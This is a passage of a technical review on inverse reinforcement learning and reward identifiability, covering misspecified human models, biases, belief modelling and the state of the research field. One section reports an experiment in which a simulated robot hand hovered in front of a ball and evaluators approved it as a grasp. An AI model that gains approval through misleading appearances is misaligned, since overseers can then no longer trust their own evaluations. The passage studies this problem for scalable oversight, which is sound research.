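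Researchers still disagree about what to expect in practice. Skalse and Abate call IRL highly sensitive to misspecification, while Hong and colleagues expect better human models to bring better rewards. The second view is reasonable for an engineer who has to infer one or two numbers in a familiar task. Someone who wants to learn a person's values from scratch doesn't have so restricted a problem, and is closer to the situation Skalse and Abate describe. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that a user who trusts their bound where log-concavity fails could make a catastrophic inference without knowing it.

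### Copying an expert's accidents

Instead of measuring the error in the reward, one can measure how badly a machine performs after learning from it. Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, did this for an expert whose environment has different transition probabilities from the learner's, as when a self-driving car learns from demonstrations in another vehicle. The learner uses the maximal causal entropy model and looks for a reward that makes it visit each state as often as the expert did. Compared with learning from an expert in the learner's own environment, the mismatch costs at most

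γ R_max Δ / (1 − γ)²

of true reward, where Δ again measures the largest difference in the transition probabilities. A small mismatch therefore causes a limited loss. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Skalse and Abate on wrong transition probabilities, because the learner here infers the reward and plans with it under the same assumptions, so part of the error cancels. Viano and colleagues also assume that the reward depends only on the state.

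They give an example in which the loss is proportional to the mismatch. One action leads to a good state worth 1 point per step for ever, and another leads to a bad state worth −1. The expert always tries to reach the good state, but equipment failure sends her to the bad one 10% of the time. The learner's equipment never fails, so to match the expert's record, the learner chooses the bad state on purpose 10% of the time. With γ = 0.9, it earns 7.2 points instead of 9, a loss of 1.8. The general formula would allow a loss of 18, which is ten times as large.

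As a remedy, Viano and colleagues propose training the learner against an imaginary opponent who sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent who takes over 10% of the time accounts for all the visits to the bad state. The learner can then aim for the good state every time, and it earns the full 9 points once the opponent is gone.

Viano and colleagues tested the robust method in five grid environments, giving the expert's moves up to a 20% chance of random disturbance and the learner's up to 10%. The standard method did worse as the difference between the two grew, while the robust one stayed close to a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's moves had little or no disturbance, the robust method sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one, which they attributed to its being too conservative. The user also has to choose how often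 the opponent takes over, which requires a rough idea of how different the expert's environment was.

### Options the person never had

An observer can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. A man who takes the slow train because he has never heard of the fast one is choosing well from the options he knows. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheaper one beside it, and a robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging.

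The damage depends heavily on which options the observer adds or leaves out. Suppose a man knows only of a bus that takes 90 minutes and a footpath that takes 120, and he takes the bus. The observer thinks he chose between the bus and two trains, which take 43 and 48 minutes, and doesn't know about the footpath. She considers two possibilities: each ten minutes of travel lowers his reward by 1 point, which is true, or raises it by 1 point. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, she gets odds of about 170 to 1 in favour of the second, because he took the slowest route on her list. If she adds the footpath but keeps the trains, the odds still favour the second, by about 8 to 1. With the correct list of two options, they are 20 to 1 in favour of the first.

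Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four grids of 20 × 20 squares, where a simulated person showed a robot a path to a goal across patches of lava. The person picked the best path from her own list, and the robot interpreted her choice using a different, randomly drawn list. They ran 24 cases for each type of error. The table shows how much less reward the robot earned than one that knew the right list, so a negative number means the error helped.

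| Was the best path on the person's list? | The robot's list | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Leaves out some of her options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Adds options she didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Does both | −0.001 |
| No | Adds options she didn't have | 0.23 |
| No | Does both | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7 points. As in the bus example, these occur when the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list. The robot then infers the opposite of what she wants, and in one example it inferred that she liked both long paths and lava.

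The first two averages are equal in size and opposite in sign, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. If the person would make the same choice from either list, swapping her list with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain, so the average loss is zero when both arrangements are equally likely. This result applies to randomly drawn lists, but real oversights aren't random. In a separate test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, although a path that stopped elsewhere would have avoided the lava. The robot assumed she had considered and rejected that path, and lost 0.67 points.

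Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should assume a long list of options, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't protect the man who doesn't know about the trains. Adding the footpath to the observer's list made her less confident in the wrong answer, but she still favoured it.

### Strong biases, modelled rightly and wrongly

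Hong and colleagues increased each bias gradually from zero. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied strong biases as well, and compared an observer who knows the bias with one who assumes ordinary Boltzmann noise. They simulated people by changing one part of the calculation behind optimal choice:

V(s) = max_a E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Replacing the maximum with a softer rule gives Boltzmann noise. Distorting the probabilities in the average gives optimism, pessimism or an illusion of control. Other changes make a person short-sighted, averse to losses or concerned only with the most intense moment of an experience. The study used simulated people because a real person's reward can't be observed and compared with the inferred one.

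In the first test, the observer had to identify one of 64 rewards from up to 30 steps of behaviour in 20 random environments. When she knew the exact bias, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that revealed more about the reward than perfect rationality did, and optimism revealed the most. Chan and colleagues picked the most favourable setting for each bias, and many settings made inference harder, so this doesn't mean that a typical bias helps.

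Biases make rewards easier to infer when they cause people with different rewards to behave differently. In one grid, a rational person walks round a hole to a prize worth 4, whether a nearer prize is worth 1 or nothing. A person who plans only five steps ahead goes for the nearer prize if it is worth 1, so their path reveals its value.

The same effect appeared in a simulated driving task, in which a driver had to merge into a lane between two slower cars and an observer had to infer how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned only a few steps ahead and cared a lot about speed overtook by leaving the road, while those who planned further ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed.

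| Steps planned ahead | Prediction loss | Similarity of inferred reward | Score when driving by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Guessing among the four possible rewards gives a prediction loss of 1.386, so the observer learned almost nothing from the driver who planned seven steps ahead. The other two columns come from a second method, and 1 is the best possible value in both. Chan and colleagues started that method's search at the true reward to keep it from getting stuck, so its figures are better than an observer could expect in practice.

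In both the random environments and the driving task, wrongly assuming Boltzmann noise did much more damage than any difference between one correctly modelled bias and another. For some biases, the observer would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep her initial guess. For example, an observer who considers two rewards equally likely has a loss of 0.69. If she misreads a short-sighted choice and becomes 95% sure of the wrong reward, her loss rises to 3.0.

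In many cases, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength still did much better than one who used the Boltzmann assumption. An observer who modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting also did better, even when the person actually planned a fixed number of steps ahead. But each simulated person had only one bias, taken from a list the researchers had written. Real people have several at once, including some that, as Chan and colleagues point out, psychologists have yet to discover.

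## Can a person's biases be learned together with the reward?

A wrong behavioural model can do serious harm, and nobody has a complete list of human biases to build a correct one from. An algorithm could instead learn the behavioural model from data, along with the reward, but it would then have to infer two unknowns from one record of behaviour. Christiano had argued informally that predictive accuracy can't show which part of a decision is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann proved theorems that formalise a version of this worry in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), published at a conference in 2018.

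### One choice and three explanations

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. The chance of that in a random deal is 1 in 990, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice could fold and give up the money she has already staked, but she calls, which means she matches Bob's bet and they compare hands.

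Perhaps she wants to win money and trusts the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. A third explanation, which isn't in the paper, is that she calls every time out of habit.

| What Alice wants | How she turns it into a choice |
|---|---|
| To win money | Judges the odds from the cards and picks the better option |
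| To lose money to Bob | Judges the odds from Bob's confidence and picks the better option |
| Nothing in particular | Always calls |

The first two rewards are exact opposites, so a friend who wanted to help Alice would need to know which one is hers.

### Every reward fits

Armstrong and Mindermann call the behavioural model a planner. A planner p takes a reward R and returns a policy, so a person is a pair (p, R). The observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy π, and looks for pairs that satisfy

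p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward, some planner satisfies this equation, because a planner can return π whatever reward it receives. Alice the habitual caller has a planner of this kind, which is equally compatible with a love of money and a love of Bob.

More observation can't separate the person's biases from their reward, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do. Observing the commuter under two timetables showed how much she minded missing a connection, but only because the observer knew how she planned.

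Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Everitt and others to show how large the loss can be. If any reward might be the true one, every policy risks at least half of the greatest possible regret, which is the shortfall from the best policy. Suppose a friend has to play the next hand for Alice, and either calling is worth 1 point to her and folding −1, or the reverse. If he always calls, he may end up 2 points short of the best choice. If he tosses a coin, he earns 0 on average, so he loses 1 point on average whichever reward is hers, and no other strategy guarantees a smaller average loss.

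### Why simplicity doesn't select the true pair

A preference for simple explanations usually overcomes theorems of this kind, and a planner that ignores its reward looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measure the simplicity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has five steps.

1. Every pair that fits the behaviour contains the policy, since applying the planner to the reward returns it. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
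2. Three degenerate pairs need little more than the policy. One joins a planner that ignores the reward to a reward of zero everywhere. Another joins a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward to a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. The last joins a planner that always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward to a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else.
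3. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. Every pair has a reversed twin. If −p is the planner that treats each reward as its opposite, then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. Two minus signs are enough to turn a woman who pursues money sensibly into one who hates money and gets everything backwards.
5. The true pair, meaning one that matches human judgements about what people want and where they go wrong, is more complex than the degenerate ones.

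Suppose the shortest program for Alice's policy has a million bits, and each extra operation adds 100 bits. Then no planner-reward pair that fits her policy can be shorter than 999,900 bits, and the degenerate pairs need at most 1,000,100 bits.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the first four steps, assuming that the programming language can express operations such as "take the maximum" briefly. They need this assumption because one could invent a language in which the single character 0 encodes the true pair. They only conjecture the fifth step. Proving it would require a formal definition of reasonable judgements about people, and anyone who had one would probably have solved the problem already.

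Their argument for this claim is that the true pair of planner and reward contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes only what people pay, while the true planner must also include how much of each price is due to bias. Centuries of work on rationality haven't produced a simple rule for working out the bias from behaviour, which is some evidence that none exists.

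The argument depends heavily on the conjecture, because the proofs show only that the true pair can't be much shorter than the degenerate ones, and a small difference in length can matter. If every extra bit halves a pair's probability, an advantage of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. Simplicity would still favour the true pair if it were slightly shorter. The reversed twin is a problem even without the conjecture, since a computer can find a minimum as easily as a maximum, and simplicity gives no good reason to prefer a reward to its opposite.

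Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that much the same result holds when the measure also counts running time. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest could still meet the requirement.

### Assumptions about mistakes

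Yet people regularly work out each other's aims, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observation. They compare the problem to Hume's principle that claims about what ought to be don't follow from claims about what is.

Most people would want to see what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. If she folds on seeing the two tens, she presumably wants the money, but this conclusion assumes that she plans the same way when the cards are face up. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest looking at how she reaches her decision. If Alice were a computer program, one could read whether it estimates its chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low. One would still have to assume that a variable labelled as the chance of winning represents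 that chance, and human brains have no such labels.

Records of behaviour can't be used to test an assumption about what counts as a mistake, because the rival pairs of reward and biases all predict the same behaviour. Researchers can still ask whether people share the assumption, and the answers vary. A 1984 study found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to a choice problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

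### Known rewards and near-optimal people

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried two more specific assumptions. Both build on the idea that a person plans the same way in similar tasks, which isn't enough by itself because the reversed twin also plans the same way everywhere.

One approach adds the assumption that the observer knows the reward in some tasks. A chess player presumably wants to win, so the observer can learn how she plans from her games and use that planner to interpret her behaviour elsewhere. The observer can partly test this by learning a planner from some of the games and checking whether it predicts the others. But a successful test doesn't show that she plans in the same way where her reward is unknown, and Shah and colleagues think that people probably have different biases in different tasks.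 The test also doesn't show that the "known" reward is right, since a father playing chess with his small daughter may be trying to lose.

The alternative is to assume that people are close to optimal. This excludes the reversed twin, which is as bad at maximising its reward as the original is good. Few people would dispute the assumption for everyday tasks, but behaviour can't confirm it, because the twin behaves identically.

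Near-optimality still doesn't exclude every degenerate pair. If a person's reward is 1 for whatever she does, she is perfectly optimal, and an observer who accepted that reward would never find a mistake. Shah and colleagues avoided this case in their experiments by making a further assumption, which can be false, that the reward depends only on where a person is and not on what she does there.

### An experiment with twelve simulated people

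Shah and colleagues simulated six people moving through random 14 × 14 grids, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty and a move could slip sideways. One person planned optimally and one was short-sighted. Two discounted hyperbolically, one naïve about her future choices and the other sophisticated. Of the last two, one was overconfident and the other underconfident about where a move would take them. Each also had a version with Boltzmann noise.

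The researchers learned a planner by training a neural network that takes a map and a reward and returns a policy. The network's structure imitates the step-by-step calculation of an optimal plan. If the reward is known, training adjusts the network until its policies match the person's. If the network is fixed, the same procedure adjusts the reward instead.

Each method received 8,000 of a person's policies. In the version with known rewards, the network learned from 7,000 policies and their rewards, and the algorithm then inferred the rewards behind the other 1,000. In the version without known rewards, the network first learned from simulated data how to plan optimally. The algorithm then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

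The researchers compared these methods with the same kind of network trained to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational planner and then left unchanged. They also tried an exact calculation of near-optimal planning that used no network. The table shows the reward a robot earned by planning with the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns of figures are averages calculated from the paper's results for each simulated person.

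| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, near-optimal start | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Fixed network, Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Fixed network, optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Exact near-optimal calculation | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |
| Learned planner, no near-optimal start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

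Learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one, as the researchers had expected. When no rewards were known, the robot earned almost nothing without the near-optimal start, as one would expect if nothing in the data separates a reward from its opposite.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. For an optimal person, the exact calculation earned 98.1% of the maximum, about ten percentage points more than either learned planner. They also concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need both learning and explicit knowledge of human biases, though they expected better networks to make learning the bias more practical.

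That conclusion fits the six people without noise, since the exact calculation did best for each of them, but over the full set of twelve both learned planners easily beat it. The exact calculation did badly with noisy people because it assumed far too little noise, and it earned only 8.7% for the Boltzmann-rational person with no other bias. Real people are noisy, so the results favour learning somewhat more than the paper's summary suggests.

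The paper's appendix also reports how well each method predicted a person's actions after the researchers moved the walls. For the optimal person, the learned planner without a near-optimal start predicted 72.4% of actions, the best result of any method, although its inferred rewards were nearly worthless. The exact calculation recovered the best rewards but predicted only 25.7% of actions. Many squares have several equally good moves, which lowers all these scores, but a developer who chose a method by its predictions would still choose the one with the worst rewards. The experiment demonstrates a danger that Steinhardt and Evans had warned of with an imagined example.

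The simulation also made the learner's task easier than it would be with real people. Each simulated person kept the same bias through thousands of similar tasks, and no real person could supply 8,000 complete policies. Skalse and Abate credit the paper with pioneering the learning of behavioural models, but they expect learned models to be misspecified too, so their theorems still apply.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

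Alice's two motives differ in what she believes as well as in what she wants, and the same is true of many apparent biases. Suppose a commuter's choices show that the route with a connection is worth −4.9 to her. She may value catching the connection at −4 and missing it at −7, and believe that she misses it three times in ten. Or she may still value catching it at −4, but value missing it at −13 and believe that she misses it one time in ten. If the true rate is one in ten, better information would change her choices in the first case but not in the second.

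Learning a person's beliefs along with the reward adds many unknowns. With 100 states and 4 actions, the person's beliefs about what follows each action consist of 39,600 independent numbers, and the policy does not contain enough information to determine even the reward.

Economists usually remove the extra unknowns by assuming rational expectations, which means people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate the beliefs from records of what happened. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. Choices alone can't generally test it, because a suitable reward can often explain a choice that came from a false belief. Asking people what they expect would provide some independent evidence.

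The opposite approach is to assume the reward is known and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study by Anderson and others on where professional tennis players choose to serve. The researchers assumed that a server gains 1 point for winning the game and nothing otherwise, and restricted the form that beliefs about each serve could take. They could then infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning.

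As a simplified example, suppose a tennis player serves wide 60% of the time and down the middle 40%, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 10. The gap in value between the two serves is log(0.6/0.4)/10 = 0.04. If she only wants to win, she believes that serving wide raises her chance of winning the game by four percentage points. If match records show that it lowers her chance by two points, her belief is false. But if she also enjoys serving wide, she may know the true odds, and her serves alone wouldn't show which explanation is right. Assuming that she only wants to win is reasonable in professional tennis, but a similar assumption about someone choosing a career would be much less reasonable.

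Discount factors raise a similar problem. According to Rawat and Rust, Abbring and Daljord showed in 2020 that choices can determine the discount factor if expectations are rational and the reward meets certain restrictions. In 2024, Yao and others showed that watching experts with different planning horizons can determine both the rewards and the discount factors. Some predictions about a new policy are possible even when the data leave the reward, beliefs and discount factor partly ambiguous, because every combination that fits the data gives the same prediction.

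Machine-learning researchers have also inferred false beliefs directly. Hong and colleagues cite work from 2018 and 2020 in which Reddy and others learned how people thought their environment worked, and so inferred their rewards more accurately. A false belief can even help an observer who knows about it to infer the reward, as Chan and colleagues found with optimism.

### What an evaluator believes she saw

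People who judge an AI system's behaviour can also have false beliefs about what the system did. In a 2017 experiment by Amodei and others, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because they thought the hand had grasped it. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) propose treating such approval as approval of what the evaluator believed she saw. An algorithm given her belief would learn that she wants the hand to grasp the ball, not hover in front of it.

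Lang and colleagues had suggested modelling only the features that people care about. Lang and Forré do this by describing a belief as a list of feature strengths, such as how firmly the hand holds the ball. A piece of behaviour ξ has true feature strengths λ(ξ), and an evaluator who sees an observation o believes in strengths ε(o). If R is the value she places on each feature, then

true value of ξ = Σ λ_i(ξ) R_i

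her score for o = Σ ε_i(o) R_i

The algorithm is given the features, both sets of strengths and her scores, and has to infer the true values. These remain ambiguous if some change in R would alter the true value of a behaviour without changing any of her scores. Lang and Forré call the belief model complete when no such change exists. This holds if the true strengths of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of her believed strengths across the observations.

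Suppose the features are grasping, worth 10 to her, and hovering, worth 0. From a front view she thinks a grasp is 80% likely, so she gives a score of 8. Grasping at 5 and hovering at 20 would produce the same score, so the front view alone can't show which she prefers. Now add a side view that convinces her the hand has grasped the ball, which she scores at 10. The observations fix both values, because

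value of hovering = 5 × 8 − 4 × 10 = 0

The algorithm learns the value of hovering although she never sees a video in which she is sure that the hand is hovering.

Completeness removes the ambiguity only when the belief model is right, and the factor of 5 also multiplies errors. If the front view actually convinced her completely, she would score it at 10. An algorithm that still used 80% would calculate 5 × 10 − 4 × 10 = 10 and rate hovering as highly as grasping.

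A human evaluator's scores can't establish that a model of her beliefs is right. Lang and Forré point out that a trivial model with "goodness" as its only feature always fits, but specifying it requires already knowing how good every behaviour really is. Whatever values one assigns to behaviour, some model of this kind reproduces her scores, just as every reward fits some planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Lang and Forré therefore assume that a useful belief model is easier to know than the values themselves, and acknowledge that this assumption is philosophical.

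Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to write down a person's features exactly. A substitute belief model is good enough if it is complete and can represent every combination of true values and scores that the person's real belief model allows. A substitute can meet the second condition if weighted sums turn its features into the person's, in a way that agrees with the person's beliefs about each observation. Lang and Forré suggest building the substitute from a large pretrained AI model, since researchers have already found ways to translate the internal states of language models into features that people understand. They leave testing this preliminary proposal in practice to future work.

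## Who continued the research, and who cites it?

Several groups kept working on inferred rewards after most alignment researchers had turned to language models, but only some were interested in AI safety. The two reasons Ng and Russell gave in 2000 for studying reward inference were not about safety. According to Rawat and Rust, Ng and Russell hoped inferred rewards would help model how people and animals learn and help engineers build agents that behave well in a particular domain.

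### One theory, several uses

Economists want a reward that predicts how people would respond to an untried policy, such as a lower tax on new cars. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in Lausanne, want machines to imitate an expert after seeing few demonstrations, and give robotic manipulation and language model alignment as examples. Under earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning, the excess error fell in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so cutting the error to a tenth required a hundred times as many demonstrations. Their guarantee improves the rate to 1/n, which reduces that requirement to ten times as many.

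Learning theorists in Milan, including Metelli and Restelli, have studied how much data IRL needs and whether a learned reward transfers to a new environment. Bergerault and colleagues study games between a leader and a follower. They consider exact recovery of the reward unnecessary for such applications and require only a reward that gives roughly the right best responses.

These groups therefore differ on what counts as a good enough reward. An economist can ignore ambiguity that doesn't change the forecast, but an alignment researcher who wants a machine to outperform the person it learned from needs a reward that also ranks policies the person never followed.

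Joar Skalse's work at Oxford was explicitly aimed at alignment. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists eleven papers from 2022 to 2025 under his full name, eight of them written with Alessandro Abate. Four are workshop papers and seven appeared at large conferences (ICML, ICLR and AAAI), so the work reached a general machine-learning audience. The alignment researchers in this area are a small and closely connected group. Stuart Russell and Adam Gleave, both associated with Berkeley, co-wrote the paper on what comparisons reveal about rewards. Leon Lang and Patrick Forré, who later proposed modelling evaluators' beliefs, co-wrote the one on learned rewards that fit the data well but are unsafe to optimise.

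### The 2025 agenda

In February 2025, Skalse tried to recruit more people. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* opens a series of eight posts and asks:

- In what form should people express goals to an AI system?
- How similar must two goals be before it is safe to optimise one in place of the other, and how should one measure the difference?
- What happens when someone optimises a goal that isn't similar enough?
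- Which learning methods eventually find a good enough goal, and how much data do they need?
- How badly do these methods fail when their assumptions about people are wrong?
- What is the best way to optimise a goal that is known to be slightly wrong?

Most of the theorems on ambiguity, distance and misspecification help answer questions on this list. The first question is more open than it looks, since reward functions are only the default. Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences of events. It can express the instruction to press a button a finite number of times, which no reward function can, but unlike a reward function, it cannot rank three buttons from best to worst.

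Skalse said he concentrated on IRL partly because it needs no labels, which means far more data exist for it than for methods that ask people to compare outputs. Some safety researchers had built their plans around IRL, usually in the cooperative form that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed, and he thought somebody should check whether it could work. He wrote that "we should probably give up on IRL" if the error in the reward turned out not to be roughly proportional to the error in the behavioural model. He also liked the problem because it was hard, and expected solving it to force progress on the rest of the theory.

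Skalse thought that, with a bit more attention, researchers could realistically develop something like a "mathematical theory of outer alignment" in perhaps one to three years, even without strong AI proof assistants. Outer alignment is the problem of specifying the right goal, and inner alignment is the problem of getting a trained system to adopt it. He acknowledged that inner alignment might be the bigger problem and that his agenda offered little help with it.

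Skalse used chess to explain why language models hadn't made reinforcement learning outdated. A program trained only on games between strong players might combine their best ideas and become slightly better than any of them, but it needs something like a reward to maximise if it is to invent new strategies and outclass the players. He wrote in early 2025 that language models were mainly automating tasks people already knew how to do, and he expected rewards to become important again once developers wanted more than that.

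He also distinguished reinforcement learning as a family of algorithms from reinforcement learning as a problem, in which a system makes a sequence of decisions and some outcomes are better than others. His theory concerns the problem, so it doesn't matter which algorithm trained the system. This is a good reply for the theorems about distance between rewards, which apply to anything that optimises a reward, but a weaker one for the theorems about IRL, which matter only if somebody infers the reward from behaviour.

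### How readers responded

Skalse published the series on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work. One reader doubted Skalse's claim that the agenda "tackles" outer alignment, but thought it contributed to practical attempts at the problem by working out which reward functions people could realistically specify. Skalse replied that this wasn't the main point. He expected the agenda either to show how reward learning can solve outer alignment in practice and prove that the method works, or to explain precisely why it can't. Another reader agreed with his preference for formal guarantees, arguing that testing a model in one environment gives no assurance about how it will act in others.

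Nobody in that exchange challenged a theorem or an assumption, and there was little other discussion. The table shows the points and comments Skalse's posts had received by April 2026.

| Post | Published | Points | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction to the agenda | February 2025 | 29 | 4 |
| Each of the other seven posts in the series | February 2025 | 9 to 19 | 0 |
| *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* | May 2024 | 67 | 10 |
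| *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* | November 2023 | 83 | 56 |
| *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* | October 2023 | 126 | 22 |

Part of the difference may come from how he published the series. All eight posts went up within seven minutes, so they competed with each other for attention, and most of them summarise papers that were already public. The post on Goodhart's law had done well with a result from the same theory, which suggests that readers weren't bored by the subject. Forum points also measure popularity rather than use. Still, the seven technical posts received no comments, which is a poor result for an author who was asking for collaborators.

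At the end of the series, Skalse wrote that he would probably not be active in the area for at least the next two years or so, because he was moving to another approach, Guaranteed Safe AI. His forecast of one to three years runs until February 2028, so it hasn't failed, but it depended on the area getting more attention, and his move would reduce that attention.

### What has appeared since

Skalse left a list of open problems, and other researchers have since worked on several of the same topics. He wanted to extend the results from a single agent to games, which Bergerault and colleagues have partly done for games between leaders and followers. He also wanted to know how much data the methods need, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give rates for rewards made of known features. He suggested studying people whose preferences change over time, and Shehab and colleagues allow the reward to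 change from step to step, though within one short task rather than over a person's life. The overlap doesn't show that any of them took the problem from his list, since data requirements and games were already established topics in machine learning.

One of Skalse's questions, directly relevant to transfer between environments, is when two rewards rank all policies identically whatever the transition probabilities. Potential shaping and multiplication by a positive constant both preserve the ranking, but Skalse gave an example of two rewards that rank policies identically and can't be turned into each other by these operations, even in combination. Suppose a woman cares only about pulling a lever, which is worth 1 point to her if a red light follows and 0.1 if a green light does. For a second woman, the values are reversed. Whatever the odds of each light, every pull has the same positive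 expected value for a given woman, so both women rank policies by how often and how soon they pull the lever. A complete description of such pairs would allow a stricter version of the STARC distance that guarantees a small loss in every environment, not just the one where the distance was measured.

Skalse had analysed at length how a wrong behavioural model affects IRL, but had done much less on learning from comparisons, which is closer to what developers of language models do. He described one case that he thought would be straightforward. If every action has a deterministic outcome and people compare whole trajectories, he expected that the Bradley–Terry formula would recover the policy ordering only if its sole error was in the noise level, as with the Boltzmann model of behaviour. He called for a more general analysis.

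Skalse also asked what a machine should do when two sources of evidence conflict. For example, people tend to say they prefer dark chocolate but choose light chocolate when offered both. Ordinary statistical methods would combine the two observations as if the models used to interpret them were both right, and could give a nonsensical answer. He suggested either treating each source as a voter and borrowing methods from voting theory, or choosing the policy with the highest worst-case score across the inferred rewards.

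### Who cites the theorems

The reference lists of recent papers show which fields use these results. In a small sample of six papers on reward identifiability from August 2025 to October 2026, three are mainly about the theory of IRL: those by Shehab and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Bergerault and colleagues. Rawat and Rust's survey, Kang's lecture note and *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) connect IRL with econometrics. None of the six is mainly about robotics, language models or AI alignment.

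At least four of them cite the 2021 paper by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, making it the most visible common source. Kang's *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the central theorem on ambiguity to both that paper and Magnac and Thesmar's 2002 work. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* cites Cao and colleagues when it introduces the ambiguity. So researchers who work on economists' models now cite machine-learning papers for a theorem that economists proved first.

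Shehab and colleagues cite the widest range of work, including Ng and Russell, Cao and colleagues, the comparison paper by Skalse and others, several Milan papers, and robotics research on learning rewards from human choices. The alignment papers are therefore part of the identifiability literature, and theorists with no particular interest in alignment read at least some of them.

In his research agenda, Skalse recommends seven papers that he did not co-author, including the one containing Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem and a 2023 paper by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. Another of the seven is by Lang and Forré, who had already co-authored a different paper with him. The list, which he calls incomplete, includes nothing from econometrics.

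Six papers on identifiability can't replace citation counts. Any paper on the topic will cite earlier work on it, so this sample can't show how many papers on robots or language models use the theorems. It also can't show whether a paper relies on a result or only lists it as related work.

Staffing estimates give a better idea of scale. Arb Research's review of technical AI safety at the end of 2025 listed "provable inverse reward learning" under safety in reinforcement learning, named Skalse, Abate and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts among the people involved, and linked to Skalse's agenda. It counted 11 papers under that heading and estimated that the equivalent of 20 to 70 full-time people worked on it. The heading also covers other problems, such as agents that learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, so the number working on identifiability must be smaller. The review estimated over 500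 for adjusting language models after their initial training, which most large developers do. The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry and said they weren't specialists in most of them, but the gap is large enough to remain even if the estimates are considerably wrong.

*Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt 2025* (2025), by a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, still lists IRL as an example of value learning, alongside learning from human feedback and training a model on written principles.

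### Funders and research programmes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks for work on these problems in its Alignment Project, which supports research on alignment. AISI's *Learning Theory*, one part of the project's research agenda, names IRL and asks when data can identify a person's true reward. AISI's version of the question is harder than the one the theorems answer. Human values concern things like suffering or biodiversity, which an AI system never observes directly, so the true reward R* depends on a hidden state of the world:

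R* : S → ℝ

The system sees only observations that depend on S, chooses actions, and perhaps receives an occasional comparison or score from a person. AISI asks under what conditions these data determine R*, and how much data it takes to learn R* to a given accuracy. If the data don't determine R*, AISI would settle for lower and upper bounds on the reward that are close enough together to rule out catastrophic actions.

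Suppose a robot knows that soup is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 points to the woman in the canteen and that stew is worth between −10 and 2. Stew might be her favourite, but it might also make her ill, so a robot that compares the lower limits will choose soup. Behaviour alone can't provide these limits, because potential shaping can add any number of points to every dish. Setting them would require outside information, such as a known reward for one dish or a maximum size for all the rewards.

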